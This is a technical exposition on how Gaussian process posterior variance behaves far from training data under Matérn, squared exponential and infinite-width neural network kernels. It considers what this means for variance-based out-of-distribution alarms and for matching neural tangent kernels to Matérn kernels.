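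In several dimensions, the squared exponential kernel has an exception when all the training inputs lie on a surface such as a plane or a sphere. The variance at any point off the surface then stays above some positive level, because a polynomial can be zero on the surface without being zero elsewhere. This gives little protection to a system that rescales every input to unit length, because its test inputs lie on the same sphere as its training inputs, and dense data on one patch of the sphere determine an analytic function on the rest of it.

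The small variances also cause numerical trouble. The condition number of the matrix K, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, measures how strongly rounding errors affect the calculation. Double-precision arithmetic can handle condition numbers up to about 10¹⁶. Karvonen and Oates show that the condition number is at least the prior variance divided by the posterior variance at any training input given the others. With a length scale of 2 and evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, the condition number for the squared exponential kernel passed 10¹⁶ with only eight points. The small noise term that GP packages add to the diagonal keeps the calculation stable, but the variance far from the data then depends partly on the size of that term.

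Popular packages such as GPy and scikit-learn use the squared exponential kernel by default. Karvonen and Oates acknowledge that noise makes this kernel far less dangerous, but they still advise against it as a default and suggest a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 instead.

### Other combinations of smoothness and tail

A kernel's behaviour near r = 0 and its behaviour at large r are separate properties, and the Matérn family offers only some of the possible combinations. The rational quadratic kernel, (1 + r²/2αℓ²)^(−α), averages squared exponential kernels with many length scales. With α = 1 it is analytic, so dense data can remove its variance even far away, and it has a very heavy tail. For 1,000 training points and s² = 0.01, the general bound guarantees a variance within 1% of the prior only beyond about 80 length scales from the data, compared with 4.0 for the squared exponential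 kernel.

When γ is just below 2, the γ-exponential kernel, exp(−(r/ℓ)^γ), has a tail almost as light as that of the squared exponential kernel, yet Vazquez and Bect's proof shows that it has the no-empty-ball property. But its functions have no derivative for any γ below 2, so it extrapolates poorly when the true function is smooth. Karvonen and Oates describe Gevrey kernels, whose functions have infinitely many derivatives but are not analytic. These kernels keep some variance wherever there is a gap in the data, but few of them have a usable formula.

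### Variance between training points

For an alarm to work, the variance must also be low at familiar inputs, most of which fall between training points. For noise-free data with local spacing h, Kanagawa and colleagues bound the variance above by a constant times h^(2ν). The lower bound from the bump argument has the same exponent, so the rate cannot be improved. Halving the spacing divides the variance by about 2 with ν = 1/2, by 8 with ν = 3/2 and by 32 with ν = 5/2. For the squared exponential kernel, the exponent can be arbitrarily large.

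In d dimensions, the spacing between n evenly spread points is proportional to n^(−1/d), so the variance falls as n^(−2ν/d). *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) cites proofs that this is the best possible rate for the squared prediction error. Noise slows the decline to n^(−2ν/(2ν+d)). In one dimension with ν = 3/2, doubling the number of points divides the variance by 8 without noise but only by about 1.7 with noise.

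These rates affect how well a threshold can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Suppose noise-free training points lie half a length scale apart. Midway between two neighbours, conditioning on those two points alone gives a variance of 0.24 with ν = 1/2, 0.03 with ν = 3/2 and 0.002 with the squared exponential kernel. With ν = 1/2, such an input can have more than a quarter of the variance of an input one length scale outside the data. With very rough kernels, the variance returns reliably to the prior, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is smaller. Values of 3/2 and 5/2 keep the variance low between training points and still raise it soon after the data end.

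### Fitting the parameters

Practitioners usually fix ν in advance, often at a half-integer to avoid computing Bessel functions, and fit the length scale by maximising the marginal likelihood. They can also repeat the fit for several values of ν and keep the one with the highest marginal likelihood. Rasmussen and Williams warn that finite noisy data will probably not distinguish values of 7/2 and above from one another, or from the squared exponential kernel. Yet the choice can greatly affect an alarm. The variance two length scales beyond complete noise-free data is 0.90 with ν = 7/2 and zero with the squared exponential kernel. The gap is smaller for a small noisy dataset but widens as data accumulate.

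A wrong value of ν also distorts the fitted length scale. Suppose noise-free data are spaced 0.1 apart and come from a process with a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1. Neighbouring values then have a correlation of 0.995. A modeller who assumes ν = 1/2 will fit a length scale of about 20, because the likelihood for this Markov process depends mainly on neighbouring pairs, and that length scale reproduces their correlation. Three units beyond the last data point, the fitted model's variance ratio is only 0.26. A kernel that is too rough for the data can therefore delay the return to the prior variance, even though its functions are the least predictable at any given length scale.

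The length scale ℓ is hard to estimate even with the right ν. In up to three dimensions, ever denser data within a fixed region identify only σ²/ℓ^(2ν), not the prior variance σ² and ℓ separately. With ν = 1/2, for example, the function's change over a small step h has a variance of about 2σ²h/ℓ. This is about 2h both for a model with σ² = 1 and ℓ = 1 and for one with σ² = 4 and ℓ = 4, so the two are hard to distinguish using data from a small region.

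Beyond the edge of the data, these two models soon disagree:

| Distance beyond the edge | Posterior variance, σ² = 1 and ℓ = 1 | Posterior variance, σ² = 4 and ℓ = 4 | Variance ratio, σ² = 1 and ℓ = 1 | Variance ratio, σ² = 4 and ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.11 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

An alarm set at a variance ratio of 0.5 would start at a distance of 0.35 under the first model and 1.39 under the second. An alarm set at a posterior variance of 0.5 would start at distances of 0.35 and 0.27, respectively. Close to the data, a threshold on the posterior variance is therefore much less sensitive to the part of the fit that the data don't determine.

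Accurate predictions do not guarantee a good length scale either. Muyskens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when the noise is close to zero, the weights a Matérn model gives to the training labels depend almost entirely on ν. Prediction error on held-out data from the same region would then differ little between a good length scale and one several times too long. With more noise, the weights also depend on the length scale, so held-out error becomes a more informative check.

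Every distance in the tables is a multiple of ℓ, so if the fitted length scale is three times too long, an input must lie three times as far from the data to reach the same variance ratio. Karvonen and Oates note that fitting the parameters often corrects overconfidence with Matérn kernels, but the labels only show how the function varies where there are data. If the function changes slowly there and quickly elsewhere, the fit will favour a long length scale, and the variance will reach the alarm threshold too far from the data.

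The problem can also affect one direction at a time. Many models fit a separate length scale for each input dimension, a method called automatic relevance determination. If the training labels do not depend on some dimension, its fitted length scale becomes very long, which helps prediction by reducing the influence of an irrelevant measurement. Suppose this length scale reaches 100 units, while the training data span just one unit in that dimension. With ν = 3/2, an input that matches a noise-free training point in every other dimension but lies ten units away in this one is only 0.1 length scales from it, and its variance ratio is 0.03. The alarm will not flag this input, even though it is far outside the training data.

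## Posterior variance under infinite-width network kernels

A modeller who picks a Matérn kernel directly chooses how correlation falls with distance. The kernel of a neural network with random weights follows from the network's depth, activation function and weight variances. With ReLU activations, the correlation between the outputs at two inputs need not fall to zero, however far apart the inputs are.

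### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of H units. Unit j applies an activation function φ to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, and the network adds up the results:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x + cⱼ).

If all the weights and biases are independent zero-mean Gaussians, and each output weight vⱼ has variance σ_w²/H, then the terms of the sum are independent and identically distributed, and the variance of the sum stays finite as H grows. By the central limit theorem, the sum becomes Gaussian as H goes to infinity. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so in this limit the network is by definition a Gaussian process.

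Radford Neal proved in the 1990s that the prior over functions defined by a one-hidden-layer network with random weights converges to a Gaussian process (GP) as the network's width goes to infinity. Williams then derived closed-form kernels for sigmoidal and Gaussian hidden units in *Computing with infinite networks*, so exact predictions from an infinite network need only the ordinary GP formulas.

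Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Each layer then receives inputs that already follow a Gaussian process, and the same argument applies again. The kernel of the final output is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. For inputs with d dimensions, its calculation starts from

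K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d

and repeats one step for each hidden layer:

**Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)].**

Here σ_b² is the variance of the biases, and u and u′ are zero-mean Gaussians with variances Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) and Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′) and covariance Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′). Each step depends only on these three values from the layer below.

The hidden layers of a real network have finite width, so the values they pass on are not exactly Gaussian, and the error could in principle build up through the layers. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the network still converges to a Gaussian process when all the layers widen together, even at different rates. Their main condition is that the activation function φ satisfies |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m. ReLU and the sigmoid meet this condition, but an exponential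 activation does not.

They also compared the exact GP with Bayesian networks of finite width, which keep a posterior distribution over their weights. The two agreed closely on five of six datasets, all small enough to sample the weights accurately. Lee and colleagues similarly compared the GP with networks trained by gradient descent, and found that the networks' accuracy approached the GP's as width increased. On images of digits and objects, the GP's variance also correlated strongly with its error. But the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the result does not show how the variance behaves far from the data.

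### The ReLU kernel depends on norms and an angle

For ReLU the expectation has a closed form:

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′)) · [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ],

where cos θ is the correlation between the two inputs in the layer below. Without biases, θ in the first hidden layer is simply the angle between x and x′. If the weights are scaled so that an input of norm 1 has a prior variance of 1, the kernel for one hidden layer becomes

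K(x, x′) = |x| |x′| κ(θ), with κ(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

The prior variance at x is |x|², which grows without limit as x moves away from the origin, and the correlation between two inputs is κ(θ), which depends only on the angle θ between them, not on their distance.

Suppose there is one training point of norm 1, with noise variance s² = 0.1. At an input x\* at angle θ to it, the posterior variance is

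|x\*|² (1 − κ(θ)²/1.1),

and the variance ratio is the expression in brackets. Along the ray from the origin through the training point, the ratio is 0.09 at every distance. At ten times the norm of the training point, the posterior variance is 9.1 against a prior variance of 100, the same as under the linear kernel.

| Angle to the training point | Correlation, one hidden layer | Variance ratio, one hidden layer | Variance ratio, two hidden layers |
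|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 30° | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 120° | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so every random function from a bias-free ReLU network satisfies f(rx) = r f(x) for positive r. A label at one point therefore provides information about f along the whole ray from the origin through that point. With any number of training points, the variance ratio depends only on the direction of x\*, not its norm.

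An alarm on the posterior variance would still flag inputs of very large norm, but only because the prior variance grows with the norm. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag inputs on the training ray beyond 2.3 times the training point's norm, and inputs at right angles to the ray with norm above 0.74. It would flag nothing with a norm below 0.71 in any direction. For example, an input with norm 0.5 in the opposite direction has a posterior variance of 0.25, even though the training label gives the model no information about it. An input on the training ray with norm 2 has a higher posterior variance, 0.36.

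An alarm based on the ratio avoids that mistake but does not depend on distance. The predicted mean also grows in proportion to the norm, so a classifier built on f does not necessarily become less confident along the ray.

A common way to remove the dependence on the norm is to rescale all inputs to the same length, as Lee and colleagues did to speed up their calculations. The prior variance is then constant, so the posterior variance and its ratio to the prior variance rank inputs in the same order. But rescaling makes an input identical to a copy ten times as long, and no input can be farther from a training point than the point in the opposite direction.

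### Depth flattens the kernel

A second hidden layer applies κ again to the angle that the first produces. Opposite inputs are uncorrelated after one hidden layer, so the second layer starts from an angle of 90° and gives them a correlation of 0.32. The ratio in the opposite direction is therefore at most 0.91, and it falls with depth to 0.58 with five hidden layers and 0.34 with ten. In the limit of infinite depth, the single training point reduces the ratio to 0.09 in every direction.

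Lee and colleagues describe this flattening for ReLU networks in general. All inputs become perfectly correlated as depth increases, whatever the weight and bias variances. With the tanh activation, the same happens when the biases dominate. When the weights dominate, the correlation between any two distinct inputs approaches a single value below 1, even if the inputs started out very similar. In both cases, the variance eventually stops depending on how far an input is from the training data. The kernels that predicted best lay close to the boundary between these two regimes, where the flattening is slowest.

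### What a bias changes

A bias in the hidden units acts like an extra input coordinate with the same value for every input, so the angle in the kernel is the angle between the extended input vectors. As x\* moves out along the training ray, the angle between its extended vector and the training point's grows, and the ratio rises. The ratio approaches a limit because the extended vector of x\* approaches a fixed direction.

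If the bias supplies half of the training point's prior variance of 1, the ratio along the ray rises from 0.09 at the training point to 0.41 at ten times its norm, and never exceeds 0.48. In the opposite direction, the limit is 0.998, compared with 1.00 for the network without a bias.

More training data lower these limits. In one dimension, each hidden unit adds a function with a single kink, and the random function is straight between kinks. If the weights and hidden biases all have variance 1, the variance of the change in slope at position t is proportional to 1/(1 + t²)², so most of the bending happens near the origin. If noise-free data fix the function's value and slope at x = 1, extrapolating in a straight line is enough to guarantee that the limiting ratio to the right of the data is at most 0.18. If the data fix them at x = 3, the bound falls to 0.014. The function is very likely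 under the model to continue in a nearly straight line, so the ratio stays low even a million units away, and a test based on it can fail to flag an input there.

A ReLU kernel can still make predictions similar to those of a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 among the training data, where the kernels' behaviour far from the data has no effect.

### Other activation functions

The error function, erf(u), is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, much like tanh. Its expectation is

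E[erf(u)erf(u′)] = (2/π) arcsin( 2K⁰(x, x′) / √((1 + 2K⁰(x, x))(1 + 2K⁰(x′, x′))) ).

*Neural-net-induced Gaussian process regression for function approximation and PDE solution* (2018) derives the corresponding layer-by-layer formula for deep networks.

The prior variance is bounded because the activation is bounded, but the correlation between a training point and a remote input still levels off at a value that depends on the angle between them. Suppose K⁰(x, x′) = x·x′, with one training point of norm 1 and output weights scaled to give a prior variance of 1 there. With s² = 0.1, the ratio of posterior to prior variance rises along the training ray from 0.09 at the training point and levels off at 0.28. At 60° it approaches 0.86, and at 90° it is 1. In the opposite direction the ratio is the same as along the training ray, because the error function is odd and so a network without biases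 satisfies f(−x) = −f(x). A ReLU network with one hidden layer lacks this symmetry, and its ratio is highest in the opposite direction.

A cosine activation behaves quite differently. D'Angelo and Henning give the kernel for one hidden layer:

σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) [exp(−σ_w²|x − x′|²/2d) + exp(−σ_w²|x + x′|²/2d − 2σ_b²)].

The first exponential is a squared exponential kernel with length scale √d/σ_w, so a larger weight variance means a shorter length scale. The second correlates each input with the mirror image of the other. It shrinks quickly as the bias variance rises, and with σ_b² = 1 its largest value is 0.14.

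The constant σ_b² comes from the output bias and, like any constant term in a kernel, stops the ratio of posterior to prior variance from returning to 1. With both variances equal to 1, as in D'Angelo and Henning's experiments, the constant makes up about two thirds of the prior variance away from the origin. Enough data would determine the bias and lower the ratio far from the data towards one third. The posterior variance would still be higher there than near the data, so an alarm threshold on posterior variance could work where a threshold of, say, 0.5 on the ratio would fail.

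In a radial-basis network, each hidden unit responds only near its centre. If the centres have variance σ_μ² in each dimension and each response has width σ_g, the kernel without an output bias is a squared exponential kernel multiplied by exp(−(|x|² + |x′|²)/2σ_m²), where σ_m² = 2σ_μ² + σ_g². With σ_g = 1 and σ_μ = 3, the prior variance falls to 27% of its central value at a distance of 5 from the origin and to 0.5% at 10. The prior variance falls more slowly when the centres are spread more widely, and as σ_μ goes to infinity the kernel becomes squared exponential.

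The next table compares the four activations for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The single training point has unit prior variance, and s² = 0.1. The entries show what happens as an input moves out along the ray through that point.

| Activation | Prior variance | Variance ratio | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Grows without limit | Stays at 0.09 | Grows without limit |
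| Error function | Levels off at 2.15 | Levels off at 0.28 | Levels off at 0.59 |
| Cosine | Levels off | Tends to 1 | Approaches the prior variance |
| Radial basis | Fades to zero | Tends to 1 | Fades to zero |

Only the cosine network fits the usual account of GP variance. Its ratio and posterior variance are both high far from the data.

### Experiments in two dimensions

D'Angelo and Henning tested these kernels on data that can be plotted. One dataset had 20 training points from a mixture of two Gaussians centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), with a variance of 0.5 in each direction. They treated the task as regression with a noise variance of 0.02, so that the infinite-width posterior was exact and the results could not be due to approximation error.

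All the network kernels D'Angelo and Henning tried fitted the labels well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly. With the squared exponential kernel, the standard deviation of f was low around the two clusters and high elsewhere. The cosine network gave qualitatively the same pattern. The radial-basis network also distinguished the clusters from their surroundings, but its uncertainty decreased towards the edges of the plot. With two ReLU layers, the uncertainty did not follow the data. They also plotted the kernel values of common architectures against the Euclidean distance between pairs of training points and found no consistent relation.

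For networks of finite width, they sampled weights from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a setting of the weights as a moving particle and uses the gradient of the posterior density to steer it towards plausible settings. This takes a lot of computation but approximates the true posterior more faithfully than most alternatives. They ran five chains of 5,000 steps, discarded the first 1,000 steps as a warm-up and kept 1,000 samples in total. Even at moderate widths, the disagreement among the sampled networks resembled the standard deviation of the corresponding GP. When they repeated the experiment as classification, with 5 hidden units for ReLU, 100 for cosine and 500 for radial basis, they found the same differences between activations.

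The two concentric rings were harder. Only the radial-basis network matched the squared exponential kernel, with high uncertainty in both the central hole and the gap between the rings. The ray argument would predict the ReLU network's failure, because the rings surround the origin and an input in the hole or the gap therefore lies on nearly the same ray as some training points.

This agreement between finite and infinite networks depends on a prior whose output-weight variance shrinks as the layer widens. In a one-dimensional test, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network either this prior or one with a fixed variance. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different. The sampler may also fail. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's uncertainty estimates worsened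 as the networks became wider.

Another option is to keep the activation and choose a prior over the weights that imitates a better kernel. D'Angelo and Henning tried one such method, the ridgelet prior, on a tanh network with 3,000 hidden units. It matches the target Gaussian process only inside a region that the modeller specifies in advance, but an alarm must also work on inputs outside that region. Their evidence for the advantage of distance-based kernels was also limited to low-dimensional data, and the advantage did not clearly carry over to images of digits.

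### Activation functions that give Matérn kernels

Meronen and colleagues worked backwards from the kernel to the activation. They took the response of the filter that turns white noise into a one-dimensional Matérn process and used it as the activation function:

φ(u) ∝ u^(ν−1/2) exp(−√(2ν) u/ℓ) for u > 0, and 0 otherwise.

With ν = 1/2, the activation function is a step followed by an exponential decay. With ν = 3/2, it first rises linearly from zero, like ReLU, but then peaks and decays. As ν grows, it approaches the bell curve of a radial-basis network.

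To see why this works, suppose the input is one-dimensional and each input weight is 1 or −1 at random. Each hidden unit then adds one copy of the response, which starts at a position set by the unit's bias, runs to the right or left, and has a random height set by the output weight. If the starting positions covered the whole line evenly, the sum would be exactly filtered white noise and the kernel would be Matérn. A ReLU unit's output, by contrast, keeps growing indefinitely once the unit is active, so data in one place constrain the function far away.

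Gaussian biases do not cover the line evenly. Few responses start far from the origin, so the prior variance fades there. Meronen and colleagues call the resulting kernel locally stationary and write it as

exp(−|x|²/2σ_m²) · k_Matérn(x, x′) · exp(−|x′|²/2σ_m²), with σ_m² = 2σ_b² + ℓ².

According to this formula, the correlation between two inputs is the same as under the Matérn kernel. Far from the training data, the ratio of posterior to prior variance therefore returns to 1, but both variances fall to zero. An alarm triggered by high posterior variance would miss very remote inputs, as it would with a radial-basis network.

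The formula is only an approximation for finite ν, and far out it can fail for the ratio too. For ν = 1/2, ℓ = 1, a bias variance of 1 and a noise-free training point at x = 2, the ratio computed from the exact kernel levels off at 0.58 instead of rising to 1. Far to the right of the training point, the function consists mostly of the decaying tails of responses that started nearer the origin, and the label at x = 2 already gives information about many of them. A larger bias variance spreads out the starting positions, so the problem begins farther out.

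In their experiments, Meronen and colleagues estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during prediction, repeats the prediction many times and measures how much the outputs vary. They first checked that the new activations did not harm ordinary predictions. On four standard classification datasets, a network with ν = 3/2 was about as accurate as the best of three GP-based methods (for example, 85.4% against 85.5% on census data and 95.8% against 96.2% on forest cover types).

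One test used an image classifier trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. The two versions differed only in the activation of one added layer near the output, and both reached 97% accuracy on the known classes. Uncertainty separated the known classes from the unknown ones with the Matérn activations, more clearly for smaller ν, but not with ReLU. In a further test, a classifier learned to recognise 100 simulated radar emitters and then received signals from emitters it had not seen. The Matérn version again separated the unknown signals better, both those similar to known emitters and those very different from them. The two versions had nearly the same accuracy (59.3% and 59.5%).

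This is good evidence that the activation matters, but it does not confirm the theory in detail. The kernel formula applies to one infinitely wide hidden layer, while these were deep, finite-width networks with an approximate posterior. Meronen and colleagues present the separation as histograms, so it is hard to tell how many unknown inputs an alarm would catch at a given false positive rate. They also warn that the activation is close to zero for most inputs, which could make training difficult, although they had trouble only with ν = 1/2.

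### Trained networks and the tangent kernel

The NNGP posterior describes an infinitely wide network trained by Bayesian inference. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that gradient descent gives the same posterior at infinite width if it trains only the last layer. When gradient descent trains every layer, the predictions depend on a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′). This kernel is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at x and x′ with respect to all its weights. In a suitably scaled network of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed during training.

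Many practitioners train several networks from different random starting weights and use the variance of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give this variance for infinitely wide networks trained to fit their labels exactly:

K(x\*, x\*) + Q K(X, X) Qᵀ − 2Q K(X, x\*), with Q = Θ(x\*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

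K is still the NNGP kernel, and X is the set of training inputs. The expression is the variance, under the NNGP prior, of the error in predicting f(x\*) from the training values with weights Q. The Gaussian process uses the weights that minimize this variance. The variance of the trained networks is therefore never below the noise-free posterior variance, and the two are equal when Θ is proportional to K.

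For bias-free ReLU networks, the ensemble's variance is close to that of the NNGP posterior. With one hidden layer and one noise-free training point, the ratio of the ensemble's variance to the prior variance is 0.65 at 60° from the training point and 0.92 at 90°, compared with 0.63 and 0.90 for the NNGP posterior. At 120° the ensemble's ratio is 1.007, so training has slightly increased the disagreement among its members. Along the training ray both ratios are zero at every distance, because the tangent kernel scales with the input norms in the same way as the NNGP kernel.

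At finite width, the tangent kernel also varies between random initializations, which adds variance inversely proportional to the width. Kobayashi and colleagues separated the sources of variance using 300 ReLU networks of 512 hidden units on a small two-dimensional problem. The variance from the random initial functions rose with distance from the training points, while the variance from the random kernels depended on the angle to them.

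A tangent kernel can also serve as the prior covariance, with the usual posterior formula. *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek, 2024) shows how to approximate this posterior covariance by training a few additional networks, without inverting a large matrix. A penalty on how far the weights move from their starting values acts as the observation noise. On a one-dimensional problem, five additional networks gave error bands similar to the exact ones. But the method reproduces the posterior for the kernel it is given, so with a bias-free ReLU network the variance ratio would still be constant along a ray.

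Both kernels are fixed before the network is trained on any labels. In the standard infinite-width limits, the network therefore learns no features, as *Beyond NNGP* (2026) points out, and finite-width networks deviate systematically from the NNGP's predictions. Training can make a network map distant inputs to similar features or close inputs to dissimilar ones, and neither kernel reflects these changes.

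## Why the two kernel families can predict alike and differ far from data

Far from the training data, the posterior variance returns to the prior variance under every Matérn kernel, but not under the ReLU NNGP kernel. Among the training data, a Matérn kernel and the NNGP kernel can still give almost the same predictions. Muyskens and colleagues showed this by comparing the weights, (K + s²I)⁻¹k\*, that each kernel gives to the training labels in the posterior mean.

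### How closely the weights match

Muyskens and colleagues first mapped the inputs to a unit sphere. They replaced each coordinate x between 0 and 1 with the pair (cos πx, sin πx), then rescaled the resulting vector to unit length. One-dimensional inputs then lie on a half circle. Without this mapping, the NNGP prediction in their one-dimensional example was close to the average of the labels.

They computed the NNGP kernel at several depths for a grid of 400 combinations of weight and bias variance. Some combinations, and more of them at greater depths, gave unusable covariance matrices in which distinct inputs had a correlation numerically equal to 1. Among the usable combinations, the weights hardly varied and nearly matched those of the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2. With about 150 training points in one dimension, no weight differed by as much as 0.00005, whether the points were evenly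 spaced or came from a quasi-random sequence.

The correlation functions agreed well at distances below about 0.5 but diverged beyond that. With dense data and almost no noise, a prediction depends mostly on nearby training points, so agreement at short distances is enough to make the predictions match. With substantial noise, the predictions match only if the modeller also chooses a suitable Matérn length scale.

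### Three benchmarks

The match was looser on more realistic problems. Muyskens and colleagues used the Friedman function, a standard test function with five inputs; satellite measurements of land surface temperature; and an eight-input formula for water flow through a borehole. For the first two, they trained on 500 points at a time. The table gives root mean squared errors, averaged over 100 random draws, for the best and worst settings of each kernel. The middle column shows results for a Matérn kernel with nothing tuned.

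| Benchmark | NNGP, best | NNGP, worst | Matérn, ν = 3/2 and ℓ = 1 | Tuned Matérn, best | Tuned Matérn, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 0.054 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 4.198 |
| Satellite temperature | 4.29 | 4,425 | 4.89 | 2.22 | 16.05 |
| Borehole | 1.52 | 1.96 | 1.29 | 0.41 | 88.99 |

The best tuned Matérn kernel had between about half and a tenth of the NNGP's error. The comparison somewhat favours the Matérn kernel, because the best setting was chosen by its error on the test data and the Matérn kernel offers a wider range of predictions to choose from, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. The wider range also makes a poor choice riskier, since a badly chosen Matérn kernel did far worse than any NNGP kernel on two of the three problems.

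The NNGP's error of 4,425 on the satellite data comes from a numerical failure. Some NNGP matrices are nearly singular, and when training points lie very close together, rounding errors can make the weights enormous. This happened in only a few draws, but those draws dominate the average.

The weights of the untuned Matérn kernel differed from those of the best NNGP kernel by 0.003 on average for the Friedman function, 0.004 for the satellite data and 0.011 for the borehole. All three differences exceed the average weight, which is about 0.002 because the 500 weights add up to about 1. The predictions on these problems are similar but not equivalent.

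### Eigenvalues on the sphere

The value ν = 3/2 has a theoretical explanation. On a sphere, the ReLU and Matérn kernels depend only on the angle θ between two inputs. A Gaussian process with such a kernel is a sum of fixed patterns, called spherical harmonics (sines and cosines on a circle), with independent Gaussian coefficients. Each pattern has a frequency j, and the kernel's eigenvalue μⱼ is proportional to the variance of the coefficients at that frequency. Dense data determine the low-frequency coefficients well whatever their prior variance, so predictions between training points depend mainly on how fast μⱼ falls at high frequencies.

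Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, prove that the rate depends on how smooth the kernel is where two inputs coincide or are exactly opposite. Write t = 1 − cos θ, which is zero when the inputs coincide. If the first term that is not a whole power of t is proportional to tᵃ, then for inputs with d coordinates the eigenvalues generally fall as

**μⱼ ∝ j^−(d + 2a − 1).**

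Near t = 0, the ReLU NNGP kernel with one hidden layer and no biases is

1 − t + (2√2/3π) t^(3/2) + …,

so a = 3/2 and its eigenvalues fall as j^−(d+2). The tangent kernel also contains the kernel of ReLU's derivative, which is a step function, and this adds a term in t^(1/2). Its eigenvalues therefore fall only as j^−d.

For a Matérn kernel, the first non-smooth term is proportional to r^(2ν) when ν is not a whole number. The squared distance between two points on the unit sphere is 2t, so this term is proportional to t^ν and the eigenvalues fall as j^−(2ν+d−1). Setting 2ν + d − 1 equal to the NNGP kernel's d + 2 gives ν = 3/2, and setting it equal to the tangent kernel's d gives ν = 1/2. Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) state both matches in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks*.

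Muyskens and colleagues interpret their finding as showing that well-converged, infinitely wide networks are essentially Gaussian processes with a Matérn kernel. The match with ν = 3/2 applies only when gradient descent trains just the last layer. For a fully trained network, the corresponding Matérn kernel is much rougher, with ν = 1/2.

The decay rate also describes only high frequencies, which a dataset in many dimensions may be too small to resolve. A sphere in ten-dimensional space has 65 patterns with frequencies up to 2, another 210 with frequency 3 and 660 with frequency 4. Five hundred labels cannot determine all 935, so predictions still depend on the low-frequency eigenvalues, which may differ between the two kernels.

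### Conditions on bias and depth

The Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 is also called the Laplace kernel. Geifman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that on the sphere, the eigenvalues of the ReLU tangent kernel with one hidden layer and biases decay at the same rate as those of the Laplace kernel. For deeper networks, they proved only that the decay is no faster. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, showed that the rates match at every depth by proving that the two kernels have the same RKHS on the sphere. A kernel's RKHS is the set of functions to which it assigns a finite norm.

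A network with one hidden layer and no biases is an exception. Its NNGP and tangent kernels both have zero eigenvalues at every odd frequency from 3 upwards, so its random functions never contain those frequencies, while functions drawn from a Matérn kernel do. Chen and Xu's power-series coefficients are consistent with this, because the leading terms for odd powers cancel when the network has one hidden layer and no bias. A second hidden layer removes the restriction, and Bietti and Bach show that further layers change only the constant in front of the decay rate.

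Biases also remove the restriction. The tangent kernel's biases can start at zero, because training changes them, but the NNGP kernel's must be random from the start. The networks in the weight comparison had random biases, so those networks meet the condition even with one hidden layer.

*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) extends the argument to other activation functions whose only irregularity is at zero. If the s-th derivative is the first to jump there, with s ≥ 1, the NNGP kernel corresponds to ν = s + 1/2 and the tangent kernel to ν = s − 1/2, under similar conditions on bias and depth. Leaky ReLU and SELU have s = 1, like ReLU, and CELU has s = 2. For infinitely smooth activations, such as GELU, or tanh in networks with biases, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of j, so no Matérn kernel with finite ν matches.

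### Similar weights with different variances

All these results concern predictions or smoothness. Muyskens and colleagues report no posterior variances, and they leave for further research whether the uncertainty of the equivalent Gaussian process could apply to trained networks.

In one of the usable NNGP matrices in their paper, the correlation between any two inputs in the domain is at least 0.94, which they call unreasonably high for most realistic data. With correlations that high, a single noise-free observation reduces the variance ratio to at most 1 − 0.94² = 0.12 everywhere in the domain, so an alarm set at 0.5 could never go off there.

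A small calculation shows how this can happen with little effect on the predictions. It compares an NNGP kernel with one hidden ReLU layer, weight variance 1 and bias variance 4 to a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and length scale 1. Both use inputs on the half circle, with noise-free labels at x = 0.45 and x = 0.55.

| Quantity | ReLU NNGP | Matérn, ν = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each label when predicting at x = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
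| Variance ratio at x = 1 | 0.04 | 0.87 |

The large bias variance adds a large, nearly constant term to the NNGP kernel, and any such term keeps the variance ratio low everywhere. A constant function has frequency zero, so changing its prior variance does not affect the decay rate. This change also has little effect on predictions near the data, because even one label largely determines the constant.

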